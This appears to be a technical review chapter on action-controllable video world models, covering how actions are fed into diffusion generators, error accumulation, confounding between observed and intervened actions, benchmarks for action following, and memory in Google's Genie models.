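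Two conversions from 2026 use the input for the noise level. A diffusion network has to know how noisy its input is, so small layers turn the noise level $k$ into numbers that rescale and shift the network's features at many points. Bagchi, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Walk through Paintings*, add the action there because every video diffusion model has this pathway. In Dianjing's version, the modulation of layer $\ell$ for the frame at time $t$ becomes

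$$\tilde m_{\ell,t} = m_\ell(k) + W_\ell\, a_t.$$

Here $m_\ell(k)$ is the original modulation and $W_\ell$ is a learned matrix applied to the robot's command $a_t$. $W_\ell$ starts as all zeros, so the action input has no effect at first and gradually gains influence during training.

Some robot models instead draw the commanded pose of the arm onto each frame. The network can follow the drawing easily, but engineers have to know exactly where every camera is. H3-World, which Wang, Chen and colleagues discuss as related work, rewrites keyboard commands as text. Text is precise enough for "walk left" but not for joint angles.

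How the actions are fed in seems to matter less than one might expect. Wang, Chen and colleagues rebuilt several designs on the same generator and scored them on WorldOracle, a benchmark that compares predicted video with film of a real robot carrying out the same commands. The basic version scored 51.6, and adding a drawing of the arm's trajectory as an input lowered the score to 50.1. In a second comparison, a version with separate action tokens scored 58.0 and one without them scored 58.4. But Bagchi and colleagues found that one generator's built-in method, which feeds in the actions as a single global signal, gave only limited precision. Both findings would make sense if what matters most is that each command reaches the frames it belongs to, by whatever route.

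Exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes helps in text-to-video generation, but doing the same with the action did not improve GameNGen and lowered Dianjing's score by 3.6 points.

### Errors that feed on themselves

During training, the past frames given to the model come from real recordings, but during play they are the model's own output. These generated frames contain small flaws that were absent from the training frames, so errors build up. Valevski and colleagues show this with a player who stands still. The picture should stay the same, but it deteriorates quickly after 20 to 30 frames, little more than a second.

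One remedy is to add random noise to the past frames during training. The noise level varies from example to example, and the network receives it as an input. The network learns to correct errors in the past frames, which keeps the picture stable for minutes during play, even when no noise is added.

However, a video can remain stable while showing the wrong outcome. When Valevski and colleagues fed GameNGen the key presses from a recorded game, its frames often diverged from the recording after a few steps, mainly because small differences in movement speed added up. The frames still looked like Doom, but the player was somewhere else in the level. This may not matter in a game, but it is an error for a robot that has to predict where a cup will stop.

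Dianjing has the same problem between chunks. Passing the last finished frames to the next chunk as ordinary pictures let spatial errors accumulate. Wang, Chen and colleagues instead pass on the last three latents, before a decoder turns them into pixels, which raised the scores on long runs by 4.8 points. When they gave the model a permanent copy of the first frame as an anchor, it copied that frame, and the score on one long track fell by 10.5 points. Other researchers address the mismatch between training and play directly by training models on frames the models themselves generated.

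### Actions recorded from play

Training GameNGen required a huge number of frames paired with key presses. Hiring people to play that much Doom was impractical, so Valevski and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play, rewarding it more for varied, roughly human-like play than for a high score. They recorded the agent throughout its training, from random button presses to competent play, and trained GameNGen on 70 million examples from these recordings.

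Ten people watched pairs of short clips, one from Doom and one from GameNGen, and picked which was the real game. They chose correctly 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips. For three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. That last figure is based on 150 comparisons and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so it doesn't mean the simulation improved with time.

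The raters only watched, so they could not test how the model responded to actions such as firing into an empty corridor or leaving a room and coming back. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the model's weak points, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play. The result is good evidence that GameNGen looks like Doom, but little evidence about how accurately it responds to a player's actions.

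One of those weak points comes from the training data, in which the recorded agent usually shot when enemies were present. If a human player shoots repeatedly at nothing, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because shooting was a sign in the recordings that an enemy was near, and using that association lowers the training error. But the player chooses actions independently of the recorded agent's habits, so the model should predict what shooting would cause. This is the gap between ordinary and interventional prediction, and it arises here even with perfect action labels.

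Random key presses would remove the association, because a random player shoots whether or not anyone is there. Valevski and colleagues trained a comparison model on random play, and it worked surprisingly well. Tested on human play, it was only slightly less accurate on the next frame, but the gap was larger after three seconds of rollout. The gap was widest in places at a medium distance from the start of the level, since a random player explores less of it. Human players also tend to shoot at enemies, so this test could not show whether training on random data had eliminated the phantom enemies.

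### Actions guessed from unlabelled video

Most video has no record of key presses. Bruce and colleagues collected internet clips of people playing two-dimensional platform games and filtered them down to 30,000 hours. Their model had to infer the controls from the footage.

It did so with a *latent action model*, where "latent" means unobserved. An encoder receives the frames up to time $t$ and also the next frame, $x_{t+1}$. It may output only one of eight codes. A decoder, which receives the earlier frames and the codes but not $x_{t+1}$, then has to predict that frame:

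$$a_t = \mathrm{Enc}(x_1, \dots, x_{t+1}) \in \{0, \dots, 7\}, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Dec}(x_1, \dots, x_t,\, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

A choice among eight codes carries three bits, far too few to describe a picture. The encoder can help the decoder most by using the codes for the most important information that the decoder can't predict from earlier frames. In a platform game, that is largely whether the character runs left, runs right or jumps.

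A second network, the dynamics model, learns to generate the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes. During play, the encoder is not needed, because the player gives Genie a starting picture and picks a code from 0 to 7 to get a new frame. The first Genie generated only about one frame a second and took in only the last 16 frames.

A learned code need not correspond to one real action, because the encoder receives only images and no record of which buttons were pressed. Holding "right" moves a character across open ground but does nothing visible against a wall, so the same button can be assigned two codes. A jump can look the same as a bounce off a springboard, so one code can represent both something the player chose to do and something that happened to the player. If a game has more than eight button combinations, some of them must share a code.

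A new player therefore has to find out what each code does by trying it, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. They report that each code kept its meaning from one starting picture to another. In a platform game called CoinRun, they used a small set of recordings labelled with real actions to translate the codes into those actions. The translation ignored what was on the screen, but with as few as 200 labelled examples, an agent trained on the codes did as well as one trained on real actions, so the codes matched the buttons well, at least in that game. A smaller version trained on robot video learned codes that moved the arm down, up and left.

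Bruce and colleagues measured control by generating a clip twice, once with the codes inferred from a real video ($\hat x_t$) and once with random codes ($\hat x'_t$), and comparing both with the real frame:

$$\Delta_t \mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x_t) - \mathrm{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x'_t)$$

PSNR measures how closely two pictures agree, pixel by pixel. A large difference in PSNR means that the codes affect the model's output, but not that they represent actions. The encoder inferred the codes from the same frames the model has to reproduce, so any useful information it passes on about those frames raises the score.

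Latent actions are still used, for example in DreamDojo, a 2026 robot model whose training data includes 44,000 hours of first-person video of people.

### Two conversions of pretrained generators

Engineers now rarely train a video model from scratch, because large video generators are available and robot recordings are scarce. The Egocentric World Model, or EgoWM, is a method for making any image-to-video generator respond to actions. Bagchi and colleagues applied it to three generators. A small network turns each command into a vector, compresses the sequence of vectors to match the generator's compressed frames, and adds the result to the generator's noise-level input. The same design worked for wheeled robots with three numbers per command (forward, sideways and turn) and a humanoid with 25.

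They scored navigation by tracking objects such as buildings through the real and predicted videos and measuring how well the outlines overlapped. Sixteen frames ahead, a version built on Stable Video Diffusion scored 55.2, while Navigation World Models, an earlier system with a purpose-built architecture, scored 33.4. The claimed improvement of "up to 65%" comes from this comparison. Two frames ahead, the gap was smaller, with scores of 62.0 and 58.4.

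Of the three converted generators, the two built on Cosmos and Wan looked more like the real frame at frame 16 than the one built on Stable Video Diffusion, but they placed objects less accurately, with scores of 47.5 and 49.7. Both compress four frames into one latent, which may make it harder to match each command to the right moment. EgoWM can also steer through paintings, but there is no real recording to compare the results with.

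Dianjing takes the minimal approach further. Wang, Chen and colleagues started from MiniMax H3, a generator with 33 billion parameters. They froze all of these and trained only 114 million new ones, or 0.34% as many, on about 65 hours of video from two types of robot. They converted both robots' commands into the same format, a list of 30 numbers that give the position, orientation and grip of each hand and how these change. They also shifted training towards high noise levels, where the generator determines layout and motion, and therefore whether the gripper touches the cup. Low noise levels mostly affect surface detail, which H3 could already generate.

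Dianjing ranked first on four of WorldOracle's five test tracks, against ten other systems. Its largest win was 70.7 to 63.0, and two of the others were by less than 0.3 points. On the remaining track, one of the long ones, it lost to GE-Sim 2.0, an earlier robot model, by 56.4 to 62.6.

### How much was there before the actions

The title *Most of the Way There* says that a strong video generator already has most of what a world model needs. Dianjing's validation-set results allow a rough check of this claim because they show the effect of adding one change at a time.

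| Version | Average of five tracks | AgiBot, human operator | AgiBot, robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 as released | 24.5 | 26.4 | 30.4 |
| + robot video, no actions | 38.7 | 45.1 | 38.0 |
| + robot commands | 52.7 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| + focus on high noise | 61.2 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| + latents passed between chunks | 63.3 | 71.7 | 66.8 |

Judged by score alone, the title is an overstatement. H3 as released reaches well under half of the final average. Training it on robot video without commands brings it to about 60% of that average, but this version cannot respond to commands. Given the first frame and perhaps a line of text, it can only continue the scene as such scenes usually go.

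The two AgiBot columns suggest how much that guess helps. When a person operated the robot, video without commands added 19 points and the commands added another 17. When a policy operated it, the video added fewer than 8 points and the commands another 26. This is probably because a skilled operator usually does what the task description suggests, while a policy sometimes fumbles, so a model needs the actual commands to predict what happened.

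The better argument for the title is that the model needed so little training. Sixty-five hours of video is hardly enough to teach an untrained network how towels hang and fruit rolls, and DreamDojo scored lower on every track with several hundred times as much. Much of that knowledge probably came from H3, and the commands gave the model a way to choose among futures it could already generate. If so, that supports the view that a model can learn a good deal about dynamics from video prediction alone and that engineers can add the controls later.

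However, Wang, Chen and colleagues ran all these comparisons on H3, so they can't separate the contribution of a strong generator from that of a good recipe. They also never tested the focus on high noise without the commands, so nobody knows how much of its 8 points has to do with actions. The 0.34% that Dianjing added is still roughly 20 times the size of Ha and Schmidhuber's entire Doom agent, which had about 6 million parameters.

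### Moving a camera, a body or an object

"Action" covers very different inputs, as the four generations of Genie illustrate.

| Model | What the user starts with | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | An image, which can be a sketch or photograph | One of eight learned codes per frame |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | An image | Keyboard and mouse |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | Text | Keyboard to move around, text to trigger events |
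| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Text or an image | Text for events, camera and sound |

Google lists a limited action space among Genie 3's weaknesses, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). Besides moving around, users can type text prompts to change the world and watch what follows. Parker-Holder and Fruchter said in a conference keynote that these "promptable world events" let users model counterfactuals. But an agent inside the world can't cause events such as rain, so seeing their results is of limited use for choosing what the agent should do.

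Genie 4 relies more on text. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced it in *Genie 4* on 27 October, and eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, a user sets the scene with a description or an image, then types live prompts to shape events, camera angles and sound. The page mentions exploring and navigating a scene, but describes only natural-language controls.

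In *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, Gangwar (2026) reports that a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a complex prompt into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. A sensible consequence of an event in Genie 4 may therefore come from Gemini's plan rather than the video model's own prediction.

The same goes for Google DeepMind's early robotics experiment. Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) also counts language instructions as actions, but its formulas separate them from motor commands, because a motor command specifies how the robot moves and an instruction specifies the desired outcome. A caption such as "the arm picks up the cup" already states the result, whereas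 a motor command to close the gripper doesn't specify whether it grasps the cup.

Some inputs move only the camera. Moving it around the coffee cup changes the view but leaves the cup where it is. The model has to get the geometry right and fill in what comes into sight. EgoWM's navigation score mostly measures how well a model does this, since buildings shift in the picture only because the robot moves.

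Moving a body is harder because the model must account for how the joints are connected and where they are now. Many parts of EgoWM's humanoid are outside its camera's view, so Bagchi and colleagues had to add the robot's initial state as an input.

Predicting how a body's movements will change an object is harder still, because the result depends on contact, weight and friction, which a picture may not show. In one WorldOracle episode, a robot hangs up a yellow towel and then a pink one. GE-Sim 2.0 moves the arms as commanded but leaves the yellow towel on the table. Dianjing predicts that both towels are hung in the right order, but Wang, Chen and colleagues report that it still gets the positions and orientations of objects wrong, and more so as rollouts get longer.

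## Whether the predicted future follows from the action

In the towel episode, GE-Sim 2.0 moved the robot's arms as commanded but left the yellow towel on the table, so it responded to the action without predicting its effect. A model responds if the video changes as the input specifies, for example if an arm moves left when commanded to. It predicts the effect if the rest of the scene also changes as it would in reality and, where chance is involved, each outcome occurs as often as it really would. Someone playing a game will mainly notice whether the model responds. The narrow sense of "world model" requires correct effects, which a model can get badly wrong even if it follows every command.

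### Seeing an action and setting it

Training on recordings teaches an action-controllable video model to estimate

$$p(o \mid h, a),$$

which is how often outcome $o$ followed when someone in the recordings took action $a$ after history $h$. An agent that is choosing an action needs

$$p(o \mid h, do(a)),$$

the interventional probability, for which someone sets the action from outside. The interface is the same in either case, with a history and an action going in and frames coming out. The two probabilities can differ when people had reasons for their actions that the model's input doesn't contain.

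Suppose a company trains a driving model on 1,000 recordings of cars approaching the same bend. In 200 of them, there is a traffic jam around the bend. It isn't visible to the camera yet, but most drivers know about it from the radio. Drivers brake in 90% of the recordings with a jam and 10% of those without.

| | Driver brakes | Driver doesn't brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam round the bend | 180 | 20 | 200 |
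| No jam | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A few seconds later the car rounds the bend, and the jam either comes into view or doesn't. A model that fits these recordings perfectly will generate a jam after braking with probability

$$p(\text{jam} \mid \text{brake}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 69\%.$$

If the car doesn't brake, the figure is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%.

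Now suppose that someone without a radio takes the wheel and tosses a coin to decide whether to brake. Braking doesn't create the jam, so it is there in 20% of cases whatever the coin says:

$$p(\text{jam} \mid do(\text{brake})) = 20\%.$$

The general formulas show where the error comes from. Let $u$ be the hidden cause, in this case whether there is a jam:

$$p(o \mid h, a) = \sum_u p(o \mid h, a, u)\; p(u \mid h, a)$$

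$$p(o \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_u p(o \mid h, a, u)\; p(u \mid h)$$

They differ only in the last term. In the recordings, braking is evidence of a jam, so the model gives the jam more weight when the action is "brake". When a coin flip decides whether to brake, braking is no longer evidence of a jam.

The model in this example is controllable but wrong about what braking causes. In its videos, braking slows the car but also makes a jam round the bend more likely. The model would still do well in an open-loop test on new recordings of the same drivers, because a jam follows 69% of their braking. Training on a million more recordings would only bring its estimate closer to 69%. But a planner that used the model to avoid traffic jams would learn not to brake, because in the model that cuts the risk of a jam from 69% to 3%. The real risk would stay at 20%, and the car would reach any jam at full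 speed.

Yu and colleagues avoid calling such predictions counterfactual. In the technical sense, a counterfactual is about one particular occasion with its chance events held fixed, such as whether this driver would have hit that lorry last Tuesday if they had braked a second earlier. An agent choosing its next action needs only the probabilities of outcomes in cases with the same history.

### When recordings are enough

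An action's effect is identifiable from recordings if unlimited recordings would determine it. Yu and colleagues give two conditions for this. No hidden factor can cause both the action and the outcome once the model has the recorded history, and the recordings must contain a wide enough variety of actions.

The braking example meets the second condition, since drivers sometimes brake without a jam and sometimes don't brake when there is one. It fails only because of the hidden cause. The company could fix that by adding the radio warning to the model's input, or by having some drivers brake at random.

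A model can predict poorly when the recorded actions lack variety, even if nothing relevant is hidden from view. If the traffic jam were visible and every driver braked for it, no recording would show what happens to a car that keeps going, and the model would have to extrapolate. This may partly explain GameNGen's phantom enemies.

Both conditions can hold in a simulator or on a laboratory table, where the log contains every command and all the information available to the robot's controller. In that case $p(o \mid h, a)$ and $p(o \mid h, do(a))$ are equal, and ordinary training on recordings is enough. Yu and colleagues say this case is less common than the recent literature suggests. More and more robot models learn from videos of people, where a second network has to infer the actions and the footage doesn't contain what the person knew. The effect of an action is then generally not identifiable.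 Even resetting the scene and trying again doesn't solve the problem, because the inferred action may be wrong.

Yu and colleagues conclude that when the conditions fail or nobody can check them, researchers have to measure the error by intervening. This means returning to the same situation, taking different actions and comparing the results with the predictions. Few benchmarks for controllable video do this.

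### Following a path

Most tests of "action following" check only whether the camera or vehicle moved as commanded. *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,900 tasks. In most tasks, the model received a picture and a camera movement, such as moving forward while turning left. Software then recovered the camera's path from the generated video and compared its direction with the command.

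HY-World 1.5, which takes key presses, had the highest trajectory accuracy, 0.7472 out of 1. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that discrete commands work better than text. That may be true for the best model, but YUME 1.5, which takes text, scored 0.7113, higher than six of the seven models that take exact camera positions.

A model can score well on this measure even if nothing in the scene reacts. A perfect 3D photograph with a camera moving through it would get full marks. This is close to the right test for a robot that only has to find its way through an empty building, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict what happens when the robot bumps into a chair.

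Path scores can also miss errors along the way. If a user holds "left" for two seconds and then "right" for two, a model that ignores both commands ends in the correct place. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) therefore scores the response in each frame, over runs of 10 to 60 seconds, and reports that this exposes failures that path scores miss. It also warns that good results on short clips don't show that a model will keep following commands.

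*ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) compared two driving models, Vista and the team's own Terra. Each received frames from a car's front camera and a path for one of nine manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. A classifier that was 94% accurate on real footage then identified the manoeuvre in the generated video. Over 2,286 cases, the classifier found the instructed manoeuvre in 30.72% of Vista's videos and 44.11% of Terra's. Part of the gap may arise because Terra takes an instruction at every frame, while Vista takes one only every 22 frames. The results are two years old and may not reflect current driving models.

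In one clip, Arai and colleagues instructed a model to slow its own car to a stop behind another car, and the car in front stopped as well. They call this "causal misalignment" but don't measure how often it happens. A possible explanation is that drivers in the recordings often stopped because the car in front was stopping, so the model may have learned that the two cars stop together without learning which one causes the other to stop.

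This doesn't lower the benchmark score, because the model's own car stopped as instructed. Arai and colleagues had also reviewed the cases and removed those in which something in front of the car might affect the result. This made the manoeuvres easier to compare but excluded many of the situations in which braking matters.

*Dual Exam* (2026) could catch such errors. It consists of 400 cases with fixed interventions, 50 of them in driving, and checks whether the requested effect occurs and whether the model preserves the prior state of the scene. A video in which a leading car brakes for no reason might fail the second check.

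### Whether anything else in the scene reacts

*WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests for consequences that the input doesn't mention. For example, the instruction might be for a person to move forward when the picture shows stairs, a loose object or another pedestrian in the way. The model has to infer that the person should climb, the object should move or the pedestrian should step aside. This is stricter than a test whose prompt already describes the result. Yang and colleagues say that several earlier benchmarks, including *WBench* (2026), use such prompts for their interaction tasks. *WBench* ran 20 models through 1,058 turns of interaction and found none that was strong on all five of its dimensions.

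*WorldExam* has 1,474 cases and also covers 20 models, but not Genie 3. Six of the models are camera-driven and take an exact camera path, seven are action-driven and take key presses, and seven are language-driven. *WorldExam* tested the camera-driven models only on static scenes, since their inputs can't move anything in a scene. The best of them, NeoVerse, scored 97.33 out of 100 for following the camera path. Of the action-driven models, only WorldPlay and LingBot-World could reliably control a visible character, so all the benchmark's results on key presses and reactions come from those two models.

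Software scores control of the character by tracking it through the video, reconstructing its path in three dimensions and comparing that path with the commanded direction. The terrain score measures whether the character rises and falls with the ground, and is zero if the character didn't move in the commanded direction. For objects and other people, GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, checks ten frames against a checklist that includes, for example, whether contact came before the object moved. The table gives the results for both action-driven models and three of the language-driven ones.

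| Model | Input | Control of the character | Terrain | Objects | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPlay | Key presses | 49.75 | 27.49 | 33.75 | 51.40 |
| LingBot-World | Key presses | 55.47 | 24.33 | 25.94 | 60.37 |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 37.28 | 44.71 | 75.96 | 85.10 |
| Vidu Q3 | Text | 27.67 | 64.39 | 71.59 | 81.91 |
| Kling 2.5 | Text | 28.40 | 35.95 | 27.70 | 66.80 |

The action-driven models were the best at moving the character but had the two lowest scores for terrain and for other people. Typically, an object stayed as it was when the character touched it, or the character walked straight through it. Visual quality did not predict these results. LingBot-World had the highest average for general video quality in this part of the benchmark, 81.61. Kling averaged 81.04 but had the second-lowest score for objects in the table.

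This comparison does not show that text is the better input for a world model, because the two groups differ in much more than their inputs. The language-driven group includes large commercial systems such as Veo and Kling, while Yang and colleagues ran the action-driven models on their own machines. The text prompts also described the scene. Some commercial systems rewrite a prompt before generating anything, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may help. This raises the same doubt as Gemini's planning for Genie 4.

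The other limitation is that the scores measure whether a reaction is plausible. Each scene is a hand-picked picture from an image generator, so there is no real outcome to compare with. The driving model from the invented example would easily pass such a test, because a traffic jam is plausible after braking. Its error appears only when someone counts how often it generates one. Low scores on *WorldExam* are therefore good evidence that a model gets effects wrong, but high scores are much weaker evidence that it gets them right.

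### Robot actions that no expert would take

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) carry out the actions in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. Their benchmark, WorldEcho, has 1,750 queries over 50 tasks. Each query has a starting scene and a sequence of commands. The simulator executes the commands from that exact starting state, and the result, including any failure, is the correct answer.

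The queries come from five sources:

- expert demonstrations, replayed as they are
- expert commands replayed in a scene with a different starting state, where they may fail
- expert commands with small changes
- commands chosen by a trained policy
- commands sampled from everything the robot can feasibly do

The last kind is closest to the coin toss in the braking example, because the commands don't depend on what an expert would have done.

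To score a prediction, a network estimates the position and orientation of each gripper from the generated frames, and a program measures how far they are from the simulator's. The program stretches or compresses time to find the best match, so a slightly late response adds little to the error. If the arm is blurred, broken or missing, the prediction gets a fixed penalty. On the simulator's own video, the network's position estimates were off by an average of 3.28 mm, small enough for this purpose. Human ratings of 40 clips mostly agreed with the automatic score, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between error and perceived agreement.

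Chen, Liu and colleagues first trained six models on expert demonstrations alone. All six did worse on the other four kinds of query. The error, which combines position and rotation in a unit equivalent to metres and includes the penalties, rose by 0.022 to 0.048. These increases are large, given that the averages over all queries ranged from 0.031 to 0.099. Part of the increase came from arms that fell apart on screen, and part from arms that looked fine but moved to the wrong place.

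WorldEcho's score covers only the robot, so a prediction in which the gripper moves correctly but the cup does something impossible would pass. Chen, Liu and colleagues show why this matters with a task in which the robot has to empty a container. In the simulator, the robot followed the policy's commands and failed to pick up the container. Given the same commands from the same start, the video model showed the robot lifting the container and pouring out the contents. They suggest the model is biased towards successful expert behaviour, which makes sense if it has rarely or never seen an attempt fail. They also cite an earlier benchmark, MiraBench, in which models' predictions did not reflect changes to the commands that should have caused failure, or were too optimistic about the result.

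This kind of error is particularly harmful to anyone using the model to compare policies, because a clumsy policy and a skilled one would both appear to succeed.

### How much wider action data has helped

Evidence from WorldEcho supports much of the view that these are the faults of young systems, and that more varied training data and better post-training will remove them. Chen, Liu and colleagues retrained their six models on data that also contained the four kinds of non-expert action. The error fell in every case, by between 19% and 48%, and the share of videos with an intact robot rose.

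They then developed a training method, WorldSync, with two additions. One is an auxiliary network that has to read the robot's future position off the video model's internal features, which pushes those features to encode the motion. The engineers remove it after training. The other addition uses pairs of simulator runs that begin in the same state and continue with different commands, A and B. The program gives the model the same noise for both, so that only the commands differ, and penalizes it according to

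$$\left\lVert\, (v_\theta^A - v_\theta^B) - (x^B - x^A) \,\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the latents of the two real futures, and $v_\theta^A$ and $v_\theta^B$ are the model's outputs for them. The model is trained to output noise minus video, so subtracting one output from the other cancels the noise and leaves the difference between the two futures, with the order of A and B reversed. A planner's choice depends on this difference.

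On ten tasks, the wider data reduced the error in the grippers' path from 0.0314 to 0.0204. Adding the new objectives reduced it further to 0.0138, less than half the original error.

How commands enter the network also mattered more here than in the experiments with Dianjing. Chen, Liu and colleagues built nine versions of the same generator and trained them on the same data. The version in which each frame's command adjusts every block of the network had a path error of 0.0137. The next best had 0.0239, and the other seven were between 0.030 and 0.035, including the three that drew the arm's trajectory as a picture.

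These gains support only limited conclusions. The added training data are of the same four kinds as the test queries, so the improved scores don't show how the models would handle a fifth kind. WorldSync's advantage over other models is also small. With the wider data, DreamDojo's error was 0.0237, against 0.0234 for WorldSync without extra robot pretraining. The benchmark also doesn't score objects, so it can't show whether the retrained models still predict successes that don't happen.

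The before-and-after evidence on camera control is more mixed. Fang and colleagues write that models specialized for camera control follow trajectories significantly better than the generators they came from. One of their two examples, HY-World 1.5, improves on its base model in trajectory accuracy, from 0.6844 to 0.7472. The other, AC3D, scores slightly lower than its base model, 0.5785 against 0.5950. AC3D is much better than its base model at retracing a path it has just taken (0.6250 against 0.4084), so the specialized training improved one aspect of its camera control, but not trajectory accuracy, which most directly tests whether a model follows commands.

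More varied action data addresses both of Yu and colleagues' conditions when researchers choose the actions themselves. Sampling commands at random fills the gaps in the recordings and breaks the link between the action and any hidden cause. This is easy in a simulator and feasible with a robot arm on a table, but hardly an option on public roads, because nobody can let cars brake at random in traffic. Developers of driving models can collect more hours of ordinary driving and label them more precisely, as Arai and colleagues did for Terra, but the labels record only what the car did, not what the driver knew. More data of that sort can make a model better at following a command to stop while it still wrongly predicts that the command will make the car in front stop too.

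## Whether a lasting state lies behind the frames

The effect of an action has to last even while that effect is out of view. Suppose the user of an interactive video model puts a cup on a table, turns to face the opposite wall, and turns back ten seconds later. In an ordinary video game the cup will still be there, because the game engine stores the cup's position and turning away doesn't change it. An action-controllable video model usually has no list of objects and their positions, only frames, and the frames generated while the user is turned away don't show the cup.

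World Labs objects that a renderer such as Genie 3 produces "what a viewer would see, not what is". This would be a serious defect in a world model in the narrow sense, because a robot deciding whether to go back for a cup needs to know whether the cup is still there.

### How a model could remember the cup

The simplest method is to keep old frames among the model's inputs. When the user turns back, the network can use the frames from before the turn to draw the cup again. GameNGen, with its window of about three seconds, would lose a cup that was out of view for ten. The problem was even more obvious in Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft from late 2024. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noted that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to make Oasis generate a new world.

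A short window limits a model less when the screen displays the state. Doom shows the player's health and ammunition in every frame, so GameNGen can copy these numbers from frame to frame for as long as the game lasts. Valevski and colleagues suggest that the model may even use them to guess whether the player has already cleared an area of enemies. This doesn't help with things the screen doesn't show, such as a cup behind the player.

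A longer window takes more computation. At 24 frames a second, one minute of video is 1,440 frames, and the model has to take account of them many times a second. Some designs therefore store the whole history but look up only part of it. *MIND* (Ye, Lu et al., 2026) describes one such design, Context as Memory, as choosing old frames by how much their field of view covers. This requires knowing where the camera was, and it can retrieve outdated frames. If the user has since moved the cup to a shelf, the history contains frames of the cup in both places, and the model has to work out which location is current.

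Another option is a compressed memory, an internal summary that the network updates as it goes, like the memory $h$ in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent. Infinite-World, a 2026 system, compresses its history at several levels and doesn't need camera positions. The summary can stay small however long the session lasts, but the network has to discard something, and training determines what. If the training videos seldom return to small objects, forgetting a cup barely raises the training loss, so a user who turns back might see the right table with a different cup on it.

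The third approach is to build an explicit 3D scene. The system estimates how far away each visible surface is, places the surfaces in a common space, and draws later views from it. The cup keeps its coordinates when the user looks away. However, if the depth estimate is wrong, the cup may hover above the table when the user sees it from the side.

Explicit scenes and stored frames also fail to capture changes that happen out of view. Suppose the cup was rolling towards the edge of the table when the user turned away. It should now be on the floor, but a perfect record of the last view would still show it on the table. To maintain a lasting state, the model has to predict what happens out of view as well as remember what it has shown. Most memory tests use scenes in which nothing moves, so a model could pass them just by storing earlier views.

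### How long Genie remembers

Google DeepMind reports two durations for its Genie models. Session length is how long a user can keep interacting with the model, and visual memory length is how long something can stay out of view and still reappear unchanged. News reports often confuse the two.

| System | Session | Memory of things out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | Consistent for up to a minute | Yes, but no duration given |
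| Genie 3 | A few minutes | Up to one minute |
| Project Genie, the consumer version of Genie 3 | 60 seconds at launch | No separate figure |
| Genie 4 | Around a minute | No figure, "can shift or drift over time" |

The figures for Genie 3 come from Parker-Holder and Fruchter, who also say that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. In their example, the trees beside a building look the same each time they come back into view. The German news site heise describes a demonstration close to the cup test, in which a character paints a wall, turns away and finds the paint still there on turning back. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* says that Genie 3 can recall changes of this kind for up to a minute. The heise article turned the claim about consistency into "a memory of several minutes", which is several times longer than the memory DeepMind claimed.

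Rivas and colleagues list the 60-second limit among Project Genie's known weaknesses. Because of that limit, users can't turn back to something they saw more than a minute ago, so they can't find out what happens when the memory runs out. Google staff said at GDC, a conference for game developers, that memory constraints make Genie 3's worlds start to lose consistency after about a minute, according to WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*.

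The reports on Genie 4 are harder to reconcile. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) reports instead that the maximum length of an experience doubled from one minute to two. Project Genie had a one-minute limit, but Genie 3 itself could run for a few minutes, so the doubling probably refers to the product's limit rather than the model's. Google DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction.

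None of these figures shows that Genie 4 remembers for longer than Genie 3. Google DeepMind acknowledges on the same page that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs, after several complex text edits, or when the user moves around the scene.

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists errors that viewers found in Google's own demonstration videos. A second castle appears as the camera moves, a castle tower changes from square to round in about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist acquires a helmet although the prompt said he wasn't wearing one. These errors happened well within a minute, in clips that Google had selected, so they are a bad sign for reliability. But nobody counted how often such errors occur, and Popular AI rightly adds that they don't prove the model lacks an internal representation of space. A network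 could keep track of a tower's location but not its shape.

### There and back in MIND

MIND, from February 2026, measures memory against a known answer. Ye and colleagues recorded 250 videos, along with the action at every frame, as volunteers walked through scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. Because the engine stores the scene, it shows exactly what should be visible when someone returns to a place.

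In the main memory test, the model receives the first part of a recording, on average about 1,100 to 1,300 frames, or roughly 50 seconds. It then receives only the actions and has to generate the rest, which is about two and a half minutes. The score is the mean squared error between the generated frames and the real ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lcm}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert \hat f_{T+i} - f_{T+i} \rVert^2$$

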